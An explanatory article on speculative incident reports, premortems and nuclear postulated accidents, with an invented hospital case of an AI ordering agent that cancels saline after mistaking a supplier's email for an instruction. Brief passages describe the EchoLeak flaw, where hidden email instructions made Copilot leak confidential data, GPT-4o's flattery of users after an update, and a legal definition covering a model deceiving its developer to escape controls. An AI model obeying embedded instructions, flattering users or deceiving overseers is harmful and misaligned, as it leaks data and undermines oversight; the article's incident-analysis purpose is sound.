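# Speculative incident reports: imagining AI accidents before they happen

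## What a speculative incident report is, and how it differs from an investigation

A speculative incident report describes an accident that has not happened as though it had, and explains what caused it. Its form comes from the reports that investigators publish after air crashes and the postmortem reviews that software engineers write after real failures. Planners, nuclear engineers, disaster trainers and novelists have all produced versions of it, and researchers now use it to think about accidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). "Speculative incident report" is a descriptive label, not an established term. The people who write these documents usually call them scenarios, vignettes, postulated accidents, or premortems, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why.

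A very short one might run like this.

> The hospital, the AI agent and the accident in this report are invented. On 3 March an AI agent that ordered supplies for a hospital cancelled the standing order for saline. On 9 March nurses found the saline store empty, and the hospital postponed 41 operations. The immediate cause was that the agent mistook a sentence in a supplier's email for an instruction to cancel. The contributing causes were that the agent could cancel orders without a person's approval and that the hospital had stopped its weekly stock count in January. The hospital missed a warning in February, when the agent cancelled an order for gloves after a similar email and a clerk restored the order without telling anyone. The hospital should require a person to approve every cancellation and bring back the weekly stock count.

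An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on other software, here the hospital's email and ordering system. The immediate cause is the last failure before the harm. Contributing causes are the conditions that let it happen or made it worse, and missed warnings are earlier events that somebody could have acted on. Each recommendation removes one contributing cause. Anyone could write these five lines without visiting a hospital.

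### How an investigation fills the same parts

In aviation, the rules for this work date from 1951, when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, adopted its first standards for accident inquiries. The current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), is Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. It requires the country where an aircraft crashes to protect the evidence by keeping the wreckage in safe custody, guarding it against theft and further damage, and photographing whatever might disappear. The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere. Its sole objective is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame.

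In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries. They note that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. People who expect to be blamed or fined tend to withhold evidence, which makes it harder to learn from an incident.

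Annex 13 also defines a contributing factor as an action, omission, event or condition whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Investigators can't rerun a flight without the factor, so they too have to imagine what would have happened. But they start with a real flight, which they know from recorders, wreckage and witnesses, and change only one thing about it. In the hospital report, both the accident and the version without the factor are imagined.

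*ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a one-page summary by the airline pilots' federation IFALPA, sets out the timetable for an investigation: a preliminary report of the facts within 30 days, a draft of the final report for consultation, when others can object, and the final report within 12 months. But in March 2026 ICAO acknowledged that some countries had ended investigations early or handed them to other organisations, so that the final report came late or never. It amended Annex 13, with effect from November 2028, to make clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all the evidence without delay.

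AI agents leave different traces. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, name three kinds of information that an investigator needs:

- Activity logs, which record what went into and came out of the agent and each of its components: the user's request, the emails or web pages the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions, all with timestamps.
- System documentation and access, meaning the exact version of the model, a record of recent changes to it, and for serious cases enough access to run the system again under the same conditions.
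- Details of the agent's tools: what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got permission to use it, and what errors came up.

At the hospital, an investigator would search the activity log for the supplier's email and the reasoning that followed it. The tool records would show whether the agent could cancel an order on its own. The change record might also show something missing from the five lines, such as an update to the model on 2 March.

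Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information it had at the time. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act, and the researchers use the term without assuming a human-like mind. The hospital report includes two contextual factors, a misleading email and an overly broad permission, and one cognitive error, but nothing about how the agent was trained.

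Ezell and colleagues discuss a real case similar to the invented one. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft addressed it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a trusted request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. The two failures might well need different fixes. In the hospital report, the writer could answer the same question in one line because he or she had chosen the answer.

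### What can contradict each kind of report

Evidence can contradict an investigator's explanation. If the log shows that the supplier's email arrived an hour after the cancellation, the email did not cause it, even if that explanation seemed to fit. Whoever writes an invented report makes up the log along with the explanation, so any contradiction has to come from critics or later events. A pharmacist, for example, might object that no hospital would depend on a single order for saline.

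Real evidence can be missing, misleading or inconclusive. Logs expire. Ezell and colleagues cite a default storage period of 30 days at the AI developer Anthropic, and agreements under which some customers' data is never stored. An agent's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions. Even a developer with full access may not find a firm cause. After an April 2025 update made its GPT-4o model flatter users, OpenAI tentatively explained that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. Invented reports seldom include such tentative explanations, which is one reason invented accidents can seem easier to understand than real ones.

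### Hindsight bias

A complete account of causes can also change how likely an accident seems. People who know an outcome tend to judge it more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) measured this bias among students at two Israeli universities in *I Knew It Would Happen*. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the students estimated the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of one of the trips, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Weeks or months after the trip, the researchers asked them without warning to recall their estimates, and then to mark which outcomes they believed had happened.

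About three quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events that they believed had happened. The share was 67% when two weeks separated the two sessions and 84% when three to six months did. For these events Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers, in percentages:

remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

A student who had given an event a 10% chance would typically recall a figure of about 58%. The effect was weaker for events that the students believed had not happened. Only 57% of the students lowered their figures for these events as predicted, too small a majority to rule out chance. The groups were also small, with 23 to 41 students in each at the second session.

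In a related experiment, Fischhoff told people how events had turned out and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing. Their answers were closer to those of people who knew the outcome than to those of people who did not. He and Beyth call the underlying tendency "creeping determinism" and suggest that it arises because people trying to make sense of an outcome give weight to the facts that fit a coherent explanation, and forget, play down or reinterpret the rest.

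In an invented report, the writer has already done that sorting. Every detail of the hospital story leads to the empty store because the writer left out the hundreds of days on which the agent read odd emails and nothing came of it. Readers may finish with the same feeling that the accident was bound to happen. This is an inference, since Fischhoff and Beyth worked with events that their students took to be real. A reader who knows that an accident is fictional may discount it.

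Fischhoff and Beyth also point out that some of the rise in estimated probability after a real event is justified. Suppose an urn holds an unknown mix of red and blue balls, and four draws, with each ball put back afterwards, give two red and two blue. The estimated chance of drawing blue next is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the best estimate rises above 50%, to 4/7 (about 57%) if every mix was equally likely at the outset. A real accident is evidence in the same way as the fifth draw, but an invented one is not, so a reader who raises their estimate after reading about one needs another reason, such as a weakness in the system that they had not thought of before.

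### Incidents, hazards and near misses

An incident can be investigated only after someone has decided that it occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human or other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such an incident. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

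Aviation uses the words "incident" and "accident" differently. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them in the process. According to Annex 13, the difference between an accident and a "serious incident" "lies only in the result", which is why aviation investigators study both.

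McGregor's paper introduced the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures modeled on aviation's records, which includes near misses as well as harm. Legislators have mostly defined incidents more narrowly. The invented hospital's glove order, which a clerk restored in time, could count as a near miss in the database but might not meet a narrower legal definition.

| Definition | What it covers | Does the glove order count? |
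|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Events that lead to actual harm | No, though it may be a hazard |
| AI Incident Database, "incident" | Alleged harm or near harm | Yes, if it came near enough to harm |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death and other serious harm, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | No |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Four listed events with the most advanced models, among them a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk | No |

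Reporting rules are most likely to leave out the missed warning, which is often the most instructive part of a report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a July 2026 review by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI, although such systems are standard in mature high-risk industries.

Incident records are weaker on causes than on definitions. The AI Incident Database draws on the popular, trade and academic press. It held 657 incidents in May 2024, when Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined it and a similar collection. They concluded that neither had the detailed fields needed to identify causes. An entry can establish that a kind of failure has happened, which an invented report cannot do, but it will rarely explain why.

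Sidhu and colleagues call the analysis of AI incidents "nascent". They cite only two examples of work on the causes of single incidents, the framework by Ezell and colleagues and an earlier exercise in which language models inferred possible causes from incident reports. The European Commission's reporting template covers the likely cause at first and root causes only in a final report, while the OECD's includes categories of cause from the outset. The Commission's form also has a field for an incident's "end date" but doesn't define whether that means the day the system was repaired or the day the harm stopped. AI companies may well do more thorough analyses in private, and outside investigators did study the agents' behaviour after the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. But because so few analyses are published, writers of speculative incident reports have few real examples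 to follow, and readers have little to compare the reports with.

### Four purposes

How much the missing evidence matters depends on what the author wants the report to do.

Some authors want to find failure modes, the particular ways in which a system can go wrong. They use the story as a prompt to check real systems. A hospital that reads the saline report can check right away whether its own ordering agent can cancel orders without approval, and the answer is useful even if no hospital ever runs out of saline. For these authors, a report succeeds if the check turns up a real weakness that people had overlooked.

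Rehearsal depends even less on the plot. Staff who act out the morning of 9 March may discover that nobody knows which nearby hospital could lend them stock, but they might have learned the same from rehearsing a flood or a strike. The organisers need an emergency that participants will take seriously, and afterwards some sign that the response has improved.

An author may instead want to persuade, for example to convince a hospital board or a parliament that a danger warrants funding or legislation. Such a report succeeds if it changes readers' minds, but this isn't evidence that it is accurate, because a false story can also change minds. If hindsight bias carries over to fiction, it helps the author persuade.

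Forecasting is the most demanding use, because the author claims that something like the invented accident will happen, and only later events can confirm that. A forecast needs a written probability and date from the start. Fischhoff and Beyth's students wrote down their probabilities, yet a few weeks or months later most of them remembered their estimates as more accurate than they had been.

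## The premortem: explaining a failure that has not happened

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why, before anyone has carried it out. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), a two-page article in the *Harvard Business Review*, described the method for managers. Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions, argued that many projects fail because people with doubts keep quiet at the planning stage. Raising a problem in an ordinary planning meeting means criticising colleagues, whereas in a premortem the leader asks everyone to explain why the project failed.

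### Klein's procedure

Suppose a hospital plans to introduce an AI system for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by how urgently they need care. Two months before launch, the project team holds a premortem.

1. The team hears the plan. From 1 June the system will read the notes and vital signs of each arriving patient and rank everyone in the waiting room. A nurse can override the ranking.
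2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. It is now December, she says, and the hospital has switched the system off after a scandal. She doesn't say what went wrong.
3. For a few minutes everyone writes down, alone and in silence, every reason they can think of. Klein particularly wants the reasons that people would normally hold back as impolitic.
4. The project manager reads out one reason. Each person in turn then reads out a different one, until the team has recorded them all.
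5. After the meeting, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The list might include these reasons:

| Who | Why the project failed | Possible change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Project manager | The launch fell in the week when the new junior doctors started | Move the launch |
| Night nurse | Every override needed a written explanation, so on busy nights the nurses stopped overriding | Let nurses override first and explain later |
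| Receptionist | Patients who spoke little English had very short notes, and the system ranked them too low | Test the system on last year's records for these patients |
| Emergency doctor | The hospital had promised savings, and cut a triage nurse before anyone knew whether the system worked | Keep the post for the first year |
| IT engineer | The network went down one Saturday and nobody could find the paper forms | Keep the forms and practise with them |
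| Finance officer | Hackers hired by a rival hospital altered the rankings | Probably none |

The report on the missing saline traced one chain of causes to one accident. The triage team instead has six rival explanations for a failure nobody has described, and has developed none of them. The team could expand any row into a speculative incident report with dates, missed warnings and recommendations.

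Several of the reasons are based on real knowledge. The night nurse has seen what her colleagues do with forms on a busy shift. The hospital can check the receptionist's reason before any patient depends on the system.

In Klein's own examples, someone in the room already knew the important fact, and imagining the failure gave them a reason to bring it up. In a session on software for planning military air campaigns, a man who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops people used in the field. The developers had a much faster shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. They substituted it, and according to Klein the project became a great success. In another session, a senior executive explained the imagined failure of a research project by saying that the team had too little time to prepare a business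 case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time limits during the 90-minute kickoff meeting. Klein offers no example of a premortem that missed the problem.

### The 30% claim

Klein supports the method with one study, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989), on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. According to Klein, the study showed that doing this makes people 30% better at "correctly" identifying the reasons for an outcome.

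The word "correctly" is a mistake, because Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Collins points out in *The premortem*, a short review of the evidence, that the researchers counted the reasons. People who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur.

The 1989 result doesn't show whether the extra reasons are as good as the others. Suppose a team lists ten reasons for failure, four of which describe real weaknesses in its plan. A 30% increase would bring the list to 13. If the three extra reasons are as good on average as the first ten, the team has found about five real weaknesses (13 × 0.4 = 5.2). If all three are padding, it has still found only four and has a longer list to check.

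Klein's summary also leaves out that certainty made more difference than timing. Mitchell and her colleagues compared past with future events and certain with uncertain ones. When people regarded an event as certain, they wrote longer explanations and relied more on specific episodes. The term "prospective hindsight" therefore stresses the less important factor. A leader who announced that the triage project was certain to fail would probably get much the same list as one who announced that it had failed. This suggests that writers of speculative incident reports gain more from committing to a definite accident than from using the past tense. Readers may gain less than writers, because they don't work out the explanation themselves.

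EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 position paper from a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, cites the 30% figure without these qualifications, as an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) are closer to the evidence in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, where they write that people generally find it easier to develop plausible reasons for an event if they imagine that it has already happened.

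### Effects on confidence

Researchers have often judged the premortem by how it changes people's confidence in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1, the influenza strain behind the 2009 pandemic, under five conditions. These included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either list. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most among those who had done the premortem.

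*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, found a similar drop in confidence with a much more mundane plan. In the study, 53 students imagined an email from their university about a possible security breach, which gave them five days to change their passwords or lose access to the network. The premortem group explained why the plan had completely failed, a "promortem" group explained why it had completely succeeded, and a third group did an unrelated task. Everyone rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100 before and after. The premortem group's confidence fell more than the other two groups' did (p = 0.024). The reported effect was large, at 0.81 standard deviations.

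In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the premortem in groups rather than alone made no detectable difference to confidence. With so few students, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

A fall in confidence is useful only if people were too confident. A premortem that made a team doubt a good plan would score just as well on these tests. Even overconfident people may do nothing about their new doubts. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), a poster with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. They predicted basketball play-offs (937 people) or fantasy football results (708), set themselves health goals (615) or solved anagrams (85). Some imagined a bad result and gave at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it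 was good or bad, or did no such exercise.

The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it led people to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, more than their own skill or effort. Participants who did a premortem were no more likely than the others to take steps to improve their results, such as doing more research or updating a prediction.

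This is a problem for Klein's account, because he expects the exercise to bring out reasons that embarrass the people in the room. If the triage team behaved like Gandhi's participants, its list would fill with hackers and network failures, and nobody would mention the nurse whose post the hospital had cut. But Gandhi's participants were individuals explaining their own imagined failures. In a team, the emergency doctor has no reason to protect the manager who made the cut, and may be glad to bring it up. The leader could also ask everyone for at least one cause that the hospital could have prevented.

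### Longer lists and better lists

The strongest evidence on the quality of the reasons comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly assigned them to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which detonates near the target, to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse, which detonates on impact.

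The researchers had based the plan on a historical case, so they knew which serious risks the people involved had missed. A panel of senior faculty members scored each team's risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used. A risk counted as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 on both. The panel also checked whether the teams had identified any of the risks missed in the real case. Premortem teams identified significantly more quality risks, recommended more effective changes, and did better at finding the missed risks.

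This is much closer to Klein's 2007 claim, because the panel could compare the answers with a real outcome, but it is still only one case. With four to six people per team, there were between 17 and 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the dissertation on the same comparison, Gallop reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it was not better on every measure.

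The comparison also doesn't show which part of the premortem helped. In Klein's version, people write alone before anyone speaks, whereas in ordinary brainstorming the talkative members can steer the group. Keysor and her colleagues cite a 1991 meta-analysis in which brainstorming groups produced fewer unique ideas than people working individually. If Gallop's teams followed Klein's steps, some of their advantage may have come from writing alone rather than from imagining a failure.

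A better test of the imagined failure would compare the premortem with another method that focuses on failure. Peabody did this in a 2017 master's thesis at Michigan Technological University, using the Worst-Case Scenario Method. In one experiment, 72 people from university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. The two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced. In another experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those who used the premortem gave more reasons. Groups came up with more solutions than individuals.

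The premortem may therefore have more to offer when people don't know a plan well, though the two experiments differed in other ways too. In both experiments, the two methods produced different kinds of reasons, so a team with a spare hour might do better to use both. Peabody's counts, like those from 1989, measure how much people wrote and what it was about, but not how many of the reasons were right.

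### Field exercises and real projects

Peabody also tested the premortem on plans that people then carried out. Fifty-two US Army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, using a premortem for half and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the other half. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less prone to fixation, the habit of sticking with an idea that isn't working. They took no longer to plan or to finish.

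*Premortem light* (2016), an earlier presentation of what appears to be the same test, reports that there were 48 cadets and that the teams' plans were better. The result is encouraging because the researchers observed what people did as well as what they wrote. But a foul on a challenge course is a small and frequent error, and the cadets found out within minutes whether a plan worked, while the triage team might wait months.

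The largest collection of real premortems comes from the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear site where contractors manage radioactive liquid waste. Staff there tried Klein's method soon after his article appeared and recorded 46 risks in about two hours. EFCOG later analysed 39 premortems from almost eight years of use. They had identified 1,232 risks in total, averaging 32 per session and ranging from 11 to 60. A typical session took three hours because the whole team also works out how to handle each risk, which Klein leaves to the project manager.

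For 19 projects, EFCOG had records of how staff later graded the risks from the premortem. Staff rated 13% of the risks as high and 81% as moderate or low, and classed the other 6% as *force majeure*, meaning major events outside the project's control. Later reviews that examined each project activity by activity found a similar mix of serious and minor risks.

EFCOG also reports that 313 of the 425 risks in the projects' risk registers, or 74%, came from premortems, and the rest from later reviews. These figures don't support its conclusion that the premortem is far more efficient than other techniques. The premortems took place first, when the obvious risks had not yet been listed, and another method used at that stage might also have found three quarters of the total. EFCOG gives no timings for other methods and has no comparison group of projects without a premortem. Its figures do show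 that a half-day session can fill most of a risk register, though about a quarter of the risks were still missing afterwards.

None of these researchers measured whether premortems prevent serious accidents, and doing so would be very difficult. Suppose that one project in 100 ends in a serious accident and that a premortem halves the risk. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 4,700 projects with a premortem and 4,700 without. Few industries and no hospitals start that many comparable projects. The case for using premortems against rare accidents therefore depends on inferring from fuller lists and fewer fouls that they make projects safer.

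### Threats that are not real

People who have to explain a failure will come up with reasons even if the plan is sound. The finance officer may have suggested hackers only because the leader had insisted that something went badly wrong. Every invented threat takes time to discuss, and some lead to safeguards that slow the project down or create new problems. If the triage team required two nurses to approve every ranking, for example, patients might wait longer.

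Supporters of the method reply that the team sorts the list afterwards. In Miller and Rosenblum's version, participants first identify plausible reasons for failure, then assess which are at all likely, and then suggest changes. EFCOG recommends a quick vote in which each person puts sticky notes on the three risks that worry them most. The hackers would probably get no votes, and discussing them would have taken the hospital team a minute or two.

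The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because sorting has weaknesses too. The people who judge the list have just spent an hour imagining the failures on it, and imagining an event can make it seem more likely. They can also reject reasons that are correct. Gallop was looking for "black swans", risks that are hard to predict and have no precedent, and a team that rejected every far-fetched reason would reject many of these. Sorting is most reliable when someone can check a reason against evidence, as the hospital can with last year's records. When that isn't possible, outside judges may help. The panel in the torpedo experiment had not taken part in the exercise, and it still rated more of the premortem teams' risks as both creative and plausible, so the extra reasons were not mostly fanciful.

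Organisations can misuse a premortem even when the team sorts its list well. Miller led a team of outside reviewers that examined military concepts and strategies for the US Defense Department and Joint Staff from 2002 to 2007. He and Rosenblum write that in a couple of dozen reviews the team always learned something new from a premortem. They also warn that opponents of a strategy inside the government can use the list to attack it, that the list or news of the exercise may leak to the press or Congress, and that some participants may weaken a plan in a futile effort to remove all risk. For these reasons they held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record, so nobody outside the group can compare the imagined failures with what happened later.

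### Premortems of AI

There appear to be few or no published examples from 2025 and 2026 of a team using Klein's procedure on its own AI system or safety plan. Researchers have applied the word "premortem" to AI more loosely. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), an October interview in the Harvard Gazette, the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes a "pre-mortem" of a major terrorist attack carried out with the help of AI. He and his co-authors wrote it for Harvard's Belfer Center, a research centre on science and international affairs. They count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, thresholds that also appear in some laws on advanced AI.

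Casper predicts that the attack would probably involve biological, chemical or cyber weapons, the main dangers that AI companies and government institutes already test for. Casper also predicts that the attackers would probably use either an open-weight model or a closed-weight model whose developer has neglected the available safeguards. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't control how people use it. People can reach a closed-weight model only through its developer, who can add safeguards such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring users. Casper says that a developer who uses all the available safeguards can make a model very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly secure.

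The Belfer Center paper starts with a definite disaster and works back to its causes, as Klein's teams do. The triage team, however, knew its own plan and could change it the next day. Casper and his co-authors are outside researchers writing about dangers across a whole industry, and they have to persuade companies and governments to act.

Casper also suggests a use that Klein does not mention. If the attack happens anyway, he hopes the paper will make the discussion afterwards better informed and help prevent a second or third attack. Investigators could compare the predicted kind of weapon and model with the real ones. But they would also have an explanation before they had collected much evidence, and would need to be careful not to fit the evidence to it.

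AI companies may well hold premortems in private. They have much the same reasons for secrecy as Miller and Rosenblum did, since journalists, regulators and anyone suing a company would be interested in a leaked list of ways its safety plan could fail.

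## Postulated accidents in nuclear engineering

A premortem gives a team reasons why its plan might fail, but no estimate of how likely the failure is or how much harm it would do. The engineers who built the first nuclear power stations in the 1950s needed both estimates, and no large power reactor had yet had a serious accident that they could study. So they worked with postulated accidents, which engineers assume in order to calculate the consequences or design against them.

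### WASH-740

In 1957 the US Congress was deciding who would pay if a reactor accident harmed the public. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had Brookhaven National Laboratory estimate the possible damage. The AEC published the estimate as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually known by its report number, WASH-740.

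The analysts imagined a typical reactor that produced 500 megawatts of heat and stood about 30 miles from a city of a million people. They considered three accidents. In the mildest, the sealed containment building around the reactor held the radioactive material and nobody died. In the worst, half of the radioactive material in the fuel escaped into the air. They estimated that this would cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

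They started their calculations from the release, working out how the weather would spread the material and what doses people would receive. They did not trace in detail the chain of failures that would cause the release. The saline report, by contrast, explained every cause and summed up the harm as 41 postponed operations.

The analysts also could not calculate how likely the worst case was, because the industry was too young to have records of reactor accidents or even of how often reactor parts failed. They asked experts instead. Some refused to give a number, and the others' guesses ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion a year for each large reactor. In a country with 100 reactors, the first figure means one such accident about every 1,000 years, and the second means about one every 10 million years. The AEC concluded only that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

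WASH-740 caused considerable public concern and led to protests, according to *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, a short online history from the Environment & Society Portal. Reactors had grown much larger by 1965, and an update that year raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage.

### Design-basis accidents

Regulators could license reactors without knowing these probabilities by drawing up a list of design-basis accidents, which are postulated accidents that a plant must be able to withstand without endangering the public. In the best-known example, the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor snaps in two and water pours out of both ends. The designer must also assume that the plant has lost its outside electricity supply and that one component of the emergency cooling system has failed. The designer then has to show by calculation that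 the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below a temperature limit, set by US rules at 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). If they would exceed it, the designer has to change the plant.

The method gives a definite answer that other engineers can check. But someone must decide which accidents are credible enough to list, and passing shows nothing about how a plant would handle unlisted accidents. The method also directs attention to the most violent failures, on the assumption that a plant that can survive a huge leak can survive a small one.

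### Event trees and fault trees

In March 1972 an AEC adviser, Stephen Hanauer, met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to discuss a new study. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probability of a major accident by adding up the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures. Engineers had some statistics on valves and pumps but none on meltdowns. The study cost $3 million over three years, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC in 1975. The NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400, in October 1975.

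Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. The first, the event tree, follows an initial fault through the success or failure of each safeguard, with a probability at each branch. Suppose that a pipe leaks once in every 1,000 years of a reactor's operation, that emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and that the containment then fails 1 time in 10. All three would happen together about once in every 1,000,000 years of operation.

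| Emergency cooling | Containment | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Reactor shuts down safely | 990 in a million |
| Fails | Holds | Fuel melts, little escapes | 9 in a million |
| Fails | Fails | Large release | 1 in a million |

The last row is the product of the three probabilities:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

A speculative incident report describes a single sequence of events. Each step the writer adds makes the whole sequence less likely, even if readers feel that it becomes more likely, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

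The multiplication is correct only if 1 in 10 is the chance that the containment fails *after* the cooling has failed. Engineers may have estimated it for a containment under ordinary strain. If steam and heat from melting fuel raise the chance to 1 in 2, a large release becomes five times as likely:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 5/1,000,000

The fuel melts as often as before, but half of the meltdowns now harm the public.

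A fault tree supplies the probabilities for the event tree's branches. Analysts start from a failure and work backwards through everything that could cause it. Suppose emergency cooling fails if both its pumps fail or if the valve they share sticks shut. Each pump fails 1 time in 20, so both fail 1 time in 400 if their failures are independent. The valve sticks shut 3 times in 400. Adding the two gives 4 in 400, which is the 1 in 100 in the event tree. The calculation also helps the designer choose between improvements. A third pump would cut cooling failures by about a quarter, while a second valve alongside the first would cut them by about three quarters.

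Fault trees suit other hazards too. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces one for radioactive waste buried in a salt mine. Most routes to the surface involve groundwater, which might reach the waste after an earthquake fault opens, somebody drills in the wrong place or workers seal the shaft badly. A volcano, a large meteorite or a nuclear weapon could release the waste directly.

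Safeguards that look independent may share a weakness that makes them fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Five cooling systems that each fail 1 time in 100 would all fail only once in 10 billion attempts if their failures were independent. In March 1975, at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because, as Slovic and colleagues note, the electrical cables that controlled them ran too close together. The operators had to cool the reactor with other pumps.

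### Searching for failures systematically

An analyst can only calculate the probability of a failure that somebody has thought of. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers therefore list every component of a system, every way it could fail and the effect of each failure. For the hospital that ran out of saline, the components would include the AI agent, the ordering software, the clerk and the weekly stock count. The software might send an order twice, send it to the wrong supplier or lose it.

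In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through a process step by step and applies guide words to each step, such as "none", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". For saline deliveries, "none" describes the accident in the invented report. "More" could mean that a hospital receives ten times the saline it needs and the pallets block a fire exit. "Late" could mean that a delivery arrives after the surgeons have started work.

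A storyteller who finds a good plot under the guide word "none" can stop there, but a HAZOP team has to go on to "more", and most of what it writes down is too dull for a story. Neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees a complete list. FMEA usually takes one failure at a time and can miss accidents that need two, while a HAZOP team still has to imagine what "more" would mean in practice. Even so, NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) credits fault trees and related methods with repeatedly revealing weaknesses that some of the best safety engineers had missed.

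### The Lewis review

In WASH-1400, Rasmussen's team estimated that each reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core meltdown per year, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. The NRC stated in the executive summary that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to cause large numbers of deaths. According to a footnote, the nuclear figures covered only deaths within a short time of the accident, which excludes deaths from cancers that appear years later.

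Some AEC officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, according to the NRC's history, and the summary's confident tone hid how uncertain the calculations were. After criticism from scientists and Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC appointed outside reviewers in July 1977, led by Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed WASH-1400 in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They could not tell whether WASH-1400's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that its margins of error were, in general, greatly understated. They found that the data were often inadequate, that some of the statistics were questionable, and that Rasmussen's team had been unable to quantify common-cause failures. They also found that the team had ignored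 or evaded some of its critics' good points, and had written so unclearly that other experts struggled to check the reasoning. The reviewers still thought that event trees and fault trees, with adequate data, were the best tools available for estimating these probabilities.

Lewis explained the verdict on television, in the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. He answered "That's exactly right" when the interviewer asked whether the findings might be right but impossible to check.

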